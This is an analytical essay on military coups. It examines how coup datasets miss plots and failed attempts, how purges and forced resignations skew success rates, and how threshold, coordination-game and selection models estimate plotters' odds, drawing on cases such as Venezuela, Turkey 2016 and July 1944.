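Coders do not need to settle whether he was guilty, though, because the fighting between army units in Aleppo makes a real attempt more likely than a hoax, whoever led it. Ben Hammou and colleagues list twelve successes for Syria, and counting this failure lowers the success rate from 71% to 67%.

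### What Western newspapers missed

Ben Hammou and colleagues made that list as part of a wider test of news coverage. They looked for every successful coup, failed coup, plot and rumour in Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia from 1949 to 1968, searching Western and Arabic newspapers, histories of the region, memoirs, and declassified British and American documents. They consulted existing coup datasets only afterwards, to compare results. The table gives their totals for the three countries and the resulting success rates.

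| Dataset | Successes | Failed attempts | Plots and rumours | Success per attempt | Success rate with plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall and Marshall | 7 | 3 | 6 | 70% | 44% |
| Cline Center | 11 | 6 | 6 | 65% | 48% |
| Ben Hammou and colleagues | 13 | 9 | 40 | 59% | 21% |

The more thorough search lowers the success rate per attempt by six to eleven percentage points and more than halves the rate that includes plots. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because Ben Hammou and colleagues accepted any event that met at least one dataset's definition. They don't think definitions can explain most of the missing plots, though, because Marshall and Marshall's definition is already very broad.

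News coverage explains the gap better. Compilers commonly use the New York Times and the news digest Keesing's. Each of the 13 successes appeared in at least one of them, but only 13 of the 38 events that Ben Hammou and colleagues class simply as plots or rumours did. The only failed attempts missing from both were the fighting in Syria in 1968 and a bomb attack on the Saudi king's camp in 1951, which may have been only an assassination attempt.

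Neither the Cline Center nor Marshall and Marshall list any events in Saudi Arabia during these twenty years, but Ben Hammou and colleagues found nine plots there. In May 1955, for example, the authorities uncovered a plan by Egyptian-trained officers to kill several members of the royal family and set up a republic. They tried and executed the plotters, but neither the New York Times nor Keesing's mentioned it.

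In Jordan, the assassination of King Abdullah in July 1951 led to a struggle over the succession. One group of officers planned a coup to put Prince Talal on the throne, while the commander of the palace guard plotted on behalf of Talal's brother, Prince Nayef. Neither plan is in any of the datasets. A leader of the first group described its plan in his memoirs, a source that compilers searching newspapers would miss.

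These omissions also affect comparisons between countries. The regional sources suggest that officers in Jordan and Saudi Arabia plotted repeatedly and that the authorities often caught them, yet the standard data show almost no coups in either country. Someone using only the standard data could conclude that rulers had discouraged officers from plotting, and so underestimate how readily officers take risks.

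Regional sources have their own biases. Newspapers with ties to a regime may spread its invented plots, and former conspirators may exaggerate their importance. The 21% figure also counts rumours as failures, so it may be too low even for these three countries. But the Western press probably gave these countries more attention than it gave many others outside the West, so coverage elsewhere could be worse.

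Ben Hammou and colleagues conclude that existing data on successful and failed coups are largely adequate, but that data on plots need far more work. The success rate per attempt is therefore a fairly sound measure of how often plotters succeed once they have moved openly.

### Purges

Many conspiracies end when a ruler dismisses or arrests the people who might have carried them out. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) covers purges of military and security officials under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Rulers carried out purges in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years (one leader observed for one year).

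Sudduth argues that rulers purge when a coup seems least likely, because a purge gives its victims a reason to strike back while they still can. A purge is therefore safest when its targets are weak.

In Sudduth's model, officers could overthrow the ruler now with probability p₁. If he left them alone, they could do so later with probability p₂. A purge of size c reduces their later chance to p₂/(1 + c), and they will put up with it as long as

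p₂/(1 + c) ≥ p₁.

Suppose the officers' chance of a successful coup is 20% now but would recover to 40% without a purge. The ruler can then choose a purge of c = 1, which halves their later chance to 20%, so they gain nothing by acting at once. If their chance is already 40% and will not improve, even a small purge gives them a reason to attempt a coup immediately.

The data fit this argument fairly well. Rulers who had taken power in a coup were less likely than others to lose it in another coup during their first few years. Sudduth thinks this is because a successful coup reveals how many armed supporters the new ruler has, which discourages challengers for a while. These rulers were also more likely than others to purge in their early years. More generally, rulers were more likely to purge when the estimated risk of a successful coup was below its usual level for their country. But cause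 and effect are hard to separate, because an early purge may have prevented a coup and so made the risk look low.

A purge can happen without a plot. Sudduth left out dismissals for incompetence and counted three kinds of target: officers popular enough to threaten the ruler, critics of his policies, and people who had planned to overthrow him or were suspected of it. In Cameroon in 1983, President Paul Biya dismissed and arrested officers over an alleged plot. Syria's Hafez al-Assad removed officers loyal to his brother Rifaat, a potential rival. In 1988, Algeria's Chadli Benjedid dismissed senior officers who opposed his economic reforms but may never have thought of overthrowing him.

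A purge may therefore stop a real plot, remove someone who might have plotted later, or target people who posed no danger. Only the first is a failed plot, so counting every purge as a failure would make the success rate far too low, while counting none would leave out some real failures.

Even when a purge breaks up a real plot, the purge's effect on the success rate depends on how likely that plot was to succeed. Suppose ten groups are plotting, five with a 60% chance of success and five with a 20% chance. If all ten went ahead, 40% would succeed on average. The ruler catches three of the groups before they can act.

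| Groups caught | Expected successes | Success per attempt | Success per plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weak ones | 3.4 | 49% | 34% |
| Three strong ones | 2.2 | 31% | 22% |

In both cases the success rate per attempt is higher than the rate per plot, because it leaves out the three groups that the ruler caught. But the rate per attempt overstates the ten plots' average latent odds, which are 40%, if the ruler catches weak groups, and understates them if he catches strong ones.

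Sudduth's findings suggest that purges remove both plots likely to fail and plots likely to succeed. Rulers tend to purge when their rivals are weak, which would mostly remove plots with poor odds. But they also single out popular officers, who might have had the best chance of success. We cannot tell from the data on purges which effect is larger. Some officers also attempt a coup because they expect a purge, which adds attempts to the record.

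### Rulers who resign under pressure

Coup lists omit some successes as well. Marshall and Marshall keep a separate list of rulers forced to resign and do not count these cases as coups. In Bangladesh in December 1990, President Ershad gave up power after senior army officers told him they would not intervene to save him. In Benin in November 1965, the president and prime minister resigned under pressure from parliament and finally from the army. Egypt's Hosni Mubarak handed power to the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces in February 2011 after weeks of protest.

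Marshall and Marshall exclude these events because, in their view, such resignations don't substantially change a regime's leadership, though they may lead to new elections. But an officer who wants the president gone may care little whether he leaves at gunpoint or after a quiet warning. If some of these resignations gave soldiers what they would otherwise have tried to take by force, the observed success rate omits easy successes. Adding 20 such cases to Powell and Thyne's 245 successes in 491 attempts would raise the rate from 50% to 52%.

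Adding only the resignations would overstate the success rate, because it would leave out rulers who refused to resign under the same pressure. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2018* broadens the category to include impeachment proceedings, whether or not they forced the ruler out. This captures some failures, but not a general's private warning that a president ignored. Many of the rulers on the list also fell mainly because of street protests, so it is unclear how many of these cases belong in a success rate for coups.

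### The direction of each error

The table compares the observed success rate with the rate that a complete and accurate record would give. For plots that ended in early arrests, it compares the observed rate with the success rate per plot.

| Gap or error in the record | Effect on the observed success rate | Evidence on its size |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts that nobody reported | Raise it | In three Middle Eastern countries, a wider search lowered success per attempt from 65–70% to 59% |
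| Real plots that ended in early arrests or purges | Raise it | In the same countries, counting plots and rumours lowered the rate from 59% to 21% |
| Forced resignations that nobody recorded as coups | Lower it | Twenty more successes would add about two percentage points to Powell and Thyne's rate |
| Invented plots | Lower it if counted; otherwise no effect | Unknown, because nobody can reliably separate them from real plots |

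## Do plotters really wait for good odds?

If plotters attempt coups only when the odds are acceptable, no large group of attempts should fail nearly every time. But in Powell and Thyne's data up to 2023, all thirteen attempts in Venezuela failed, while six of seventeen succeeded in Sudan and nine of thirteen in Haiti.

### Thirteen failures in Venezuela

If every attempt had an even chance of success, thirteen in a row would fail about once in 8,000 times. That figure overstates how unusual Venezuela is, because nobody chose it in advance. It stands out because its record is the most extreme among the eleven countries at the top of the list, and thirteen straight successes would have stood out just as much. Among eleven countries with thirteen attempts each, the chance that at least one would have all failures or all successes is about 1 in 370.

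Chance is enough to explain the records of Sudan and Haiti. If every attempt had even odds, a country with seventeen attempts, like Sudan, would have six or fewer successes about 17% of the time, and one with thirteen, like Haiti, would have nine or more about 13% of the time.

Venezuela's plotters probably faced worse odds than that. By the usual statistical standard, their thirteen failures are compatible with a chance of success of up to 21% per attempt, or up to about a third after allowing for the fact that Venezuela was picked as the worst of eleven countries. Under the threshold rule, a 20% chance is worth taking if success would be four times as good as failure would be bad. If success would be only as good as failure would be bad, a 20% chance is worth taking only if waiting would be at least 60% as bad for a plotter as failing.

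Mild punishment could have made such odds acceptable. Hugo Chávez spent two years in prison after leading a failed coup in 1992, then won the 1998 presidential election. Misjudgement is just as plausible. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz discusses a book on coups by Naunihal Singh of the US Naval War College. Singh argues that Chávez's attempt had widespread support but failed because the plotters broadcast a garbled message. If so, Chávez may have had reasonable odds until the broadcast.

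The thirteen attempts may also have influenced one another. In Democracy Paradox's interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh says that officers deciding whether to back a coup consider how the last one went. Each failure would then make the next more likely, and a long run of failures would be less surprising than if the attempts were independent. Rabinowitz doubts that this effect is strong, since officers can blame earlier failures on the incompetence of earlier plotters. The other countries near the top of the list don't show it either, because their success rates differ about as much as they would by chance.

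### Joining the side that will win

Plotters usually control only a small part of the army, so the outcome depends on what everybody else does. Singh's book, *Seizing Power*, treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this with two older views of a coup, as a battle that the stronger side wins or as a kind of election that the more popular side wins.

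Suppose an army has ten regiments, and each commander wants to be on the same side as most of the others. If they all expect the others to join a coup, they will join too and it will succeed. With the same regiments, weapons and grievances, the coup will fail if they all expect the others to stay loyal.

Singh based the account partly on long interviews with officers in Ghana. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), most told him that their political views had little to do with the side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side and didn't want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause. Some backed the side that was starting to win, even though they preferred the other, because they feared a civil war.

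In the first hours of a coup, plotters therefore try to seize the main broadcasting station and announce that they have already won, since the claim may come true if enough officers believe it. A general's public support helps because, as Singh explained on WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, people assume he would not appear in public unless he expected to succeed. Governments can use the same method. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh credits the broadcast with defeating it.

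In August 1991, the Soviet coup plotters had the support of the top commanders and much more force than their opponents. Boris Yeltsin's camp spread the story that the plotters were decrepit and that their troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that soldiers would obey, called off their attack on the parliament, and soon lost. An estimate of their odds based on military strength a week earlier would have been far too high.

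This makes the threshold rule hard to apply. A plotter can find out where the regiments are and when the president will travel, but he can't observe how officers will react to a broadcast they have not yet heard. He also can't safely ask many of them beforehand, because any of them might report him.

Critics of Singh think loyalties formed before the coup matter more than he allows. Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and cites the Japanese coup attempt of February 1936, when junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo. Some undecided officers seemed ready to join them until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. Almost nobody was willing to defy a ruler they considered divine. Rabinowitz makes a similar point about a 1967 attempt in Ghana, which ended when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters.

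Fixed loyalties should make it easier for plotters to judge their odds in advance, but the Tokyo officers still misjudged theirs. They too regarded the emperor's authority as divine, and had hoped to replace his advisers, not to fight him.

### Insiders and outsiders

Singh finds that attempts led by senior officers succeed more often. He divides attempts into those from the top of the army (generals), the middle (majors and colonels, who command its fighting units) and the bottom (captains, sergeants and ordinary soldiers). His data cover 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000, of which 238 succeeded. Of the 471 attempts, 197 came from the middle or the bottom.

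*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares success rates by the coup leaders' political position instead of by rank alone. It classes plotters as elite officers if they already belonged to the political leadership, for example as defence ministers, chiefs of staff or junta members, and as combat officers if they did not. Gamal Abdel Nasser led Egypt's 1952 coup as an outsider, so it counts as a combat officers' coup even though a general took part. His 1954 coup counts as an elite officers' coup because he was by then in the junta, though still a colonel.

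| Leaders | Attempts, 1950–2017 | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48% |

The overall rate of about one half is therefore an average of two very different rates. Regional differences in success rates also match the mix of insiders and outsiders in each region. The predicted rates in the next table are based on success rates of 76% for elite officers and 29% for combat officers in every region.

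| Region | Attempts | Share by combat officers | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 181 | 66% | 45% | 46% |
| Americas | 142 | 58% | 49% | 50% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 77 | 62% | 47% | 47% |
| Asia | 62 | 45% | 55% | 56% |

The match is closer than samples of this size would normally give, so some of it must be luck. Europe, with only fifteen attempts, fits badly, since four succeeded and the mix predicts seven.

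These figures are hard to reconcile with a single threshold near 50%. Combat officers made 60% of the attempts and failed in seven in ten of them. If they judged their odds correctly, many must have accepted odds below 30%.

Elite officers and combat officers might have different thresholds. In the family of distributions used earlier, with mean latent odds of 20%, success rates of 76% for elite officers and 29% for combat officers imply thresholds of about 70% and 11%. A high threshold makes sense for a defence minister, who already shares in power and can wait. But a combat officer with nothing to fear from waiting would have a threshold of 11% only if success were about eight times as good as failure was bad. That ratio seems too high for most people who risk execution.

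Combat officers may instead have had worse opportunities, worse information, or both. Albrecht and colleagues attribute the gap to elite officers' greater ability to coordinate a plot. A chief of staff also knows most of the other commanders and can guess what they will do, whereas a captain may know only his own barracks. The record may exaggerate the gap a little, because a general whose plan is going badly can often drop it and return to ordinary politics before acting openly.

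The gap is only partly consistent with Capozza's claim that the actors with the least firepower succeed most often. Colonels, who command the fighting units, do worse than generals, as the claim implies. But captains and sergeants also have little firepower, and they belong to the group that mostly fails.

Even if combat officers with a 29% chance of success had made every Venezuelan attempt, the probability of thirteen straight failures would be only about 1 in 86. That is still unusual, but much less unusual than 1 in 8,000.

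### Amin, Turkey and the July plot

Some plotters act at poor odds because they expect to be worse off if they wait. Idi Amin is the standard example, but his odds in January 1971 may have been good. He commanded Uganda's army, and Sudduth notes that he kept the support of most of it while President Obote tried to undermine him. Obote's threat gave Amin reason to act even at poor odds, but that doesn't mean his odds were poor.

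Pakistan's coup of 1999 was similar. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad and badly placed to respond. The army refused to obey the new chief, and within 17 hours it had arrested him and Sharif. Sudduth chose these cases to show that purges can provoke coups, so we can't infer from them how often threatened officers win. Rulers prefer to purge rivals who look weak, which suggests that attempts forced by a purge usually have poor odds. Obote and Sharif lost power because they underestimated their rivals.

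The Turkish officers who attempted a coup on 15 July 2016 seem to have faced a more sudden version of the same choice. Turkish authorities say that an officer revealed the plan to the intelligence service that afternoon, and that the plotters then moved the start from 3 a.m. the next day to that evening. This account comes from the side that won, and the plotters' reasoning is less certain than the events that followed. The timing supports the account, since few people would choose to take over a city on a Friday evening, when the streets are still full.

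The plotters then seized the state broadcaster, as they should under Singh's theory, but they failed to kill or capture President Erdoğan, who spoke to the nation through a mobile phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that capturing one station is no longer enough to convince a country that a coup has succeeded.

If the account of the leak is right, the threshold rule explains why the plotters went ahead. Suppose success was as good as failure was bad (B = C = 1). With nothing to fear from waiting, they would have needed a 50% chance of success. Once the plan had leaked, giving up probably meant arrest. If arrest was 80% as bad as a failed coup (W = −0.8), their threshold fell to 10%. Nobody knows what odds they expected, but with that threshold they would have gone ahead even if the leak had cut their chances from 60%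 to 25%.

Some of the German officers who tried to kill Hitler and overthrow his regime on 20 July 1944 accepted poor odds for a different reason. Henning von Tresckow, one of the leading conspirators, is the clearest case. Fabian von Schlabrendorff, a fellow conspirator who survived, later recalled that Tresckow urged them to go ahead whether or not the attempt could succeed, to show the world and posterity that the German resistance had dared to act. This account rests on his memory, and other conspirators had other motives.

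To include this motive in the threshold rule, let V be the value a plotter places on having tried, whatever the outcome. He acts if pB − (1 − p)C + V > W, so his threshold becomes

t = (C + W − V) / (B + C).

With B = C = 1 and W = 0, a plotter with V = 0.8 needs only a 10% chance of success, the same as the Turkish officers after the leak. If V is larger than C + W, he will act at any odds.

The conspirators of July 1944 did not act at the first opportunity. Claus von Stauffenberg took a bomb to meetings with Hitler on 11 and 15 July but did not set it off, partly because Heinrich Himmler was absent. Orbach notes that the conspirators considered Hitler's death essential because they expected soldiers to stay loyal to him while he lived. On the afternoon of 20 July, when it was still unclear whether Hitler had survived, they influenced many officers by assuring them that the whole army had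 joined the coup. But they failed to take the radio stations, and once Joseph Goebbels announced that Hitler was alive, even their supporters began to desert.

### Plotters who overestimate their odds

Even plotters who insist on good odds will often act when their odds are poor if they can't judge those odds accurately. This happens even when their estimates are right on average, because those who overestimate their chances are more likely to act.

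Suppose plotters get 1,000 opportunities and act only when they put their chance of success at 50% or more. The true chance is 30% at 800 of the opportunities and 60% at the other 200. In each group, half the plotters estimate their odds correctly, a quarter estimate them 25 percentage points too high, and a quarter estimate them 25 points too low.

| True odds | Estimated odds | Opportunities | Attempts | Expected by plotters | Actual successes |
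|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 200 | 0 | – | – |
| 30% | 30% | 400 | 0 | – | – |
| 30% | 55% | 200 | 200 | 110 | 60 |
| 60% | 35% | 50 | 0 | – | – |
| 60% | 60% | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 60% | 85% | 50 | 50 | 42.5 | 30 |
| All | | 1,000 | 350 | 212.5 | 150 |

The plotters expected to win 61% of their attempts but won only 43%. Those who overestimated their odds had a quarter of the opportunities but made 71% of the attempts. With perfect information, plotters would have taken only the 200 good opportunities, and the filter would have raised the success rate from the mean latent odds of 36% to 60%. Because of their errors, it raised the rate only to 43%.

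The actual success rate is also below the 50% threshold, even though no plotter knowingly accepted worse odds. A success rate of one half could therefore come from cautious plotters who overestimated their chances or from bolder ones who judged them accurately.

Competition between plotters makes this worse. If an attempt has a 30% chance of success and a single group has a 25% chance of overestimating those odds, the chance that at least one of five independent groups overestimates them is 76%. The most optimistic group then acts, even if the other four judge the odds correctly.

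A careful plotter could allow for this. In the example, only plotters whose true chance is 30% ever estimate it at 55%, so a plotter who knew the pattern of errors would ignore that estimate and wait. But few plotters lead enough coups to learn how much to trust their estimates.

### Do stronger defences deter attempts?

Under the threshold rule, stronger defences should mainly reduce the number of attempts, not the share that succeed. The political scientist Erica De Bruin tested this for counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets up other security forces to offset the army. She used data on security forces in many countries over time and 16 case studies. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d'état* reports that counterbalancing makes attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist, but is not associated with fewer attempts.

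This is close to the opposite of what a strong filter would produce. It isn't conclusive, because rulers who expect coups are more likely to build rival forces, which could hide a deterrent effect. Plotters may also find it hard to tell whether a rival force will fight. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, likewise argues that coup-proofing measures don't necessarily make officers less inclined to attempt coups, though they can keep rulers in office longer.

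Other evidence shows plotters holding back. In Japan in the early 1930s, the Cherry Blossom Society, a group of mid-ranking officers, twice abandoned plans for a coup after senior generals withdrew their support or prepared to resist. Some of Singh's interviewees had considered a coup for years before attempting one. Singh told Democracy Paradox that coups are rare in established democracies and entrenched dictatorships. Poor odds may deter plotters there, but he suggests that the authorities may also catch plots early, or that people may see these governments as more legitimate.

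Plotters also seem to respond to the rewards of success. From the 1980s, foreign governments and lenders increasingly cut off aid after coups. Singh reports that coups are less common where new rulers are more likely to lose aid, and he thinks the risk of losing it helped to reduce the number of coups.

Most plotters probably avoid attempts they consider hopeless, so some selection does occur, but attempts with poor odds still go ahead. Elite officers behave much as the threshold model predicts, since they can usually wait and they win about three quarters of their attempts. The model fits combat officers less well. Most of their attempts fail, so they must often be acting on poor odds, either knowingly or by mistake, and we can't tell which from their success rate.

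## What do statistical models of selection find?

A researcher could test whether a rival security force makes coups less likely to succeed by comparing the success rates of all recorded attempts in countries with and without such a force. This comparison can give the wrong answer if plotters hold back when their odds are poor.

Suppose 100 groups are plotting in countries without a rival force such as a presidential guard. Half are strong, with a 70% chance of success, and half are weak, with a 40% chance. Every group makes an attempt if its chance is at least 35%, so all 100 do, and on average 55 succeed. Another 100 groups, also half strong and half weak, are plotting in countries that have a presidential guard, which lowers every plot's chance of success by the same amount.

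| Effect of the guard on every plot | Odds of strong plots | Odds of weak plots | Attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 70% | 40% | 100 | 55% |
| 10 points lower | 60% | 30% | 50 | 60% |
| 15 points lower | 55% | 25% | 50 | 55% |
| 25 points lower | 45% | 15% | 50 | 45% |

If the guard lowers every plot's chance of success by 15 percentage points, the weak groups give up and the success rate stays at 55%, so the guard appears to make no difference. If it lowers each plot's chance by 10 points, the success rate rises and the guard appears to help the plotters.

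A regression on attempts alone makes the same comparison while holding other measured factors constant, and it can be wrong in the same way. Comparing strong plots only with other strong plots would correct the error, but no dataset records how many regiments each group of plotters could count on.

### Modelling attempts and outcomes together

Political scientists usually deal with selection effects by adding to their data the country-years in which nobody made an attempt. The economist James Heckman published the basic method in 1979, and Van de Ven and Van Praag adapted it to yes-or-no outcomes in 1981.

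Their version joins two probits. A probit is a regression for yes-or-no outcomes. It multiplies each measured factor by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability using Φ, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−1.7) is about 4%. For each country-year, the model assumes that

- someone makes an attempt if A + u > 0, and
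- an attempt would succeed if S + v > 0.

A and S are the weighted totals of the measured factors, such as income or the size of the presidential guard. u and v represent the unmeasured factors, and each follows a standard normal distribution. We observe whether S + v is above zero only in country-years with an attempt.

The model also includes ρ, the correlation between u and v. Let Φ₂(A, S, ρ) be the probability that both conditions hold. A country-year has a probability of 1 − Φ(A) of no attempt, Φ₂(A, S, ρ) of a successful one, and Φ(A) − Φ₂(A, S, ρ) of a failed one. A computer searches for the weights and ρ that make the actual record most probable. The success rate among attempts is Φ₂(A, S, ρ)/Φ(A), while Φ(S) estimates the latent odds, the chance that an attempt would succeed whether or not anybody makes one.

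If ρ is positive, the unmeasured factors that encourage attempts also help them succeed. We would expect this if plotters wait until they know that a key regiment will join them. If ρ is negative, attempts tend to happen where the prospects are worse than the measured factors would predict, perhaps because desperate officers expect a purge. If ρ is zero, attempts are a fair sample of country-years with the same measured factors, and a regression on attempts alone is good enough.

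The size of ρ matters a great deal because attempts are rare. The next table assumes that 4.3% of country-years have an attempt, that half of the attempts succeed, and that there are no measured factors.

| Correlation ρ | Success per attempt | Latent odds in an average country-year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 50% | 74% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 7% |

Plotters could weigh their odds even if the correlation, ρ, were zero. They might respond only to things researchers have measured, such as the size of the guard. The effects of cautious plotters, who raise ρ, and desperate ones, who lower it, could also cancel out.

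### A variable that affects attempts but not success

To estimate ρ reliably, researchers need something that changes how often people attempt coups without changing any given plot's chance of success. Suppose that, in the example without a guard, foreign lenders announce that they will cut off any new junta. Success becomes less attractive, so plotters now act only if their chance of success is at least 50%, up from 35%. The weak groups drop out, attempts fall by half and the success rate rises from 55% to 70%. If attempts had halved for reasons unrelated to their odds, the rate would have stayed at 55%. The rise therefore shows that plotters select on their odds, as long as the announcement did not itself change those odds.

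Some variables may affect both whether people attempt a coup or uprising and whether they succeed. Without a variable that affects only the attempt, the model can separate the two effects only by relying on the exact shape of the bell curve it assumes, and there is no particular reason to trust that shape.

Such a variable is hard to find. The lenders' announcement could make officers less willing to join a coup once it starts, and in Singh's account the outcome depends on who joins. Researchers also disagree about what causes coups. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, tested 66 of roughly 100 proposed causes in three million combinations. With so many candidates and no standard model, it is difficult to show that a factor affects attempts but not outcomes.

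### Estimates for coup-proofing

Jonathan Powell, who compiled the coup data with Thyne, applied the selection model to coup-proofing in his doctoral dissertation, *Coups and Conflict* (2012), which covers 151 states from 1962 to 2008. He describes his analysis as the first to separate the onset of coups from their outcome in a large sample of countries. He distinguishes structural coup-proofing, which divides the armed forces so that plotters struggle to coordinate, from "spoils", which keep soldiers content. The table compares countries with low and high values of each measure, usually the 20th and 80th percentiles.

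| Measure | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending per soldier | Falls from 3.3% to 1.9% | Falls |
| Armoured vehicles per soldier | Falls by 31% | No clear effect |
| Paramilitaries' share of all personnel | No clear effect | Falls by 31% |
| Index of rival forces' number and size | No clear effect | Falls from 69% to 36% |
| Number of separate ground forces | No clear effect | Falls from 77% to 22% |

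Structural coup-proofing therefore appears to defeat coups without deterring them, as De Bruin also found. The same doubt applies here, since rulers who fear a coup are more likely to create rival forces. The data on rival forces are also so patchy that the index leaves out 49 countries and more than 71% of the observations.

Powell considered the two-equation model necessary because a presidential guard might affect both attempts and outcomes. In discussing the results, however, Powell interprets the weights on the measured factors and not the correlation between the unmeasured ones. The weights show which kinds of coup-proofing go with fewer attempts or fewer successes, but not whether plotters act on knowledge that researchers lack.

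Some results also depend on the version of the analysis. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) uses data from 1961 to 2000 and concludes that both kinds of coup-proofing deter coup activity. Yet *Coup Proofing: Latent Concept and Measurement*, apparently referring to this article, reports that Powell found no significant link between the number of ground forces and either attempts or outcomes. In the dissertation, the same kind of measure lowers the predicted success rate from 77% to 22%. An effect that large should not depend so heavily on the sample or the choice of control variables.

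Prompted by a similar null result, Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) argue in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* that dividing the army has a U-shaped effect. In their account, dividing it makes coups riskier to organise until there are about two equally strong forces, but further division may make attempts and successes more likely again.

A model that allows only a steady rise or fall could miss this pattern. Suppose the yearly chance of an attempt is 6% with one dominant force, 3% with two equal ones and 6% again with more division. The best straight line through these points is flat, so a researcher using such a model would find no effect of division on attempts.

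Using data from 1975 to 1999, Böhmelt and Pilster found strong support for the U-shape in attempts but not in outcomes. This fits the threshold rule better than Powell's results do, because plotters who wait for acceptable odds would respond to a divided army mainly by making fewer attempts. But it is still weak evidence of selection, because a real effect on outcomes would be much easier to miss than one on attempts, since only the few country-years with an attempt can be used to estimate it.

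### Estimates for regime types

*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Zhu 2024) uses the selection model to explain why coup attempts are much more common under some kinds of regime than others but succeed at similar rates under all of them.

| Regime | Country-years | Attempts | Attempts per 100 country-years | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 5,303 | 122 | 2.3 | 51.6% |
| Monarchy | 1,056 | 25 | 2.4 | 56.0% |
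| Dominant party | 2,569 | 82 | 3.2 | 53.7% |
| Personal rule | 1,477 | 113 | 7.7 | 44.2% |
| Other | 322 | 39 | 12.1 | 53.8% |
| Military | 638 | 110 | 17.2 | 48.2% |

In slides for the project *Prospective Impact of Expected Coup Outcomes on Coup Attempts*, Zhu claims that success rates this similar "cannot be due to chance" and gives this as a reason to use a selection model. The rates do look as if every attempt had the same odds, since a chi-squared test shows that they differ by less than chance alone would typically produce. But selection is only one possible reason. The table would look much the same if officers under military rule wanted power more often but faced the same odds as plotters elsewhere.

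Using a selection model, Zhu found that military and personal regimes face significantly more coup attempts than dominant-party regimes, even after controlling for economic performance, political violence and previous coups. Most factors had no significant effect on whether an attempt succeeded, although attempts were less likely to succeed in richer countries.

Zhu interprets the lack of significant effects on success as support for the idea that plotters choose their moment. That would be reasonable for a regression on attempts alone, where selection can hide differences between regimes, but the selection model is meant to correct for this. If military regimes were easier to overthrow and plotters adjusted their behaviour to match, the corrected success equation should show the difference. The lack of a significant effect suggests either that regime type has little effect on the underlying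 odds of success or that the model could not estimate the effect accurately.

Zhu estimates a correlation (ρ) of 0.709 with a p-value of 0.445, so the evidence of selection is not statistically significant. Zhu concludes that selection bias may be weaker than expected. But the estimate is large and imprecise. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.93, so a conventional 95% interval would include every possible correlation from −1 to 1. The data are therefore consistent with a strong tendency to act when the odds are good, a tendency to act when they are bad, or no selection.

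Part of the problem is the variable Zhu used to separate attempts from outcomes, the number of previous coups in the country. Zhu assumes that this number affects whether people attempt a coup but does not directly affect whether they succeed. Singh's claim that officers look at how the last coup went casts doubt on this assumption. The variable also predicted attempts poorly, since Zhu describes its estimated effect as not "substantially significant". If a variable barely changes the number of attempts, researchers can't use it to see how the success rate changes when attempts become rarer.

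The time since the last coup might have worked better as a predictor. In Powell's model, a country has a 38% chance of a coup attempt one year after a coup, 17% after five years and about 5% after ten. But a recent coup changes who commands the army and how united it is, so it probably affects the outcome of the next attempt too.

### Coups as a coordination game

Baker and colleagues instead start from a theory of how people decide whether to join a coup and estimate the quantities in it from the historical record. The theory is a global game, a coordination game in which each player has slightly different information about the situation.

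Let A now be the share of potential participants who join. The regime has strength θ and falls if A is at least θ. A regime with θ at or below 0 falls even if nobody joins, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everybody does. Between these extremes, a coup succeeds if enough people expect it to, as in the earlier example of the army with ten regiments. If everyone knew θ exactly, theory could not predict whether such a coup would succeed.

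Private information removes this ambiguity. Each person sees the regime's strength with some error. Someone who sees an extremely weak regime will join regardless of what others do. A person who sees a slightly stronger regime can count on those people to join, so he joins too, and the same reasoning applies in turn to people who see still stronger regimes. A similar chain runs downwards from people who think the regime is invincible and so stay out. If private information is accurate enough, the two chains meet at a single cutoff, and people join only if the strength they see is below it.

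The cutoff determines a critical strength, θ*, and the regime falls if its actual strength is no greater than this. Set the cost of joining a failed coup to 1 and call the benefit of joining a successful one b. When the errors are tiny, the person exactly at the cutoff has no idea whether he is more or less optimistic than everybody else. He therefore considers every share of participants from 0 to 1 equally likely, so he puts the chance that at least θ* will join at 1 − θ*. He is indifferent between joining and staying out when his chance of success is 1/(1 + b). Setting these equal gives

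θ* = b/(1 + b).

If success is as good as failure is bad, b is 1 and the coup topples any regime with strength up to 0.5. If success is three times that good, the coup topples regimes with strength up to 0.75, because people will join at worse odds. A larger reward therefore makes a coup in this game both more likely to happen and more likely to succeed. This is a problem for the selection model, which requires a variable that affects only whether people try.

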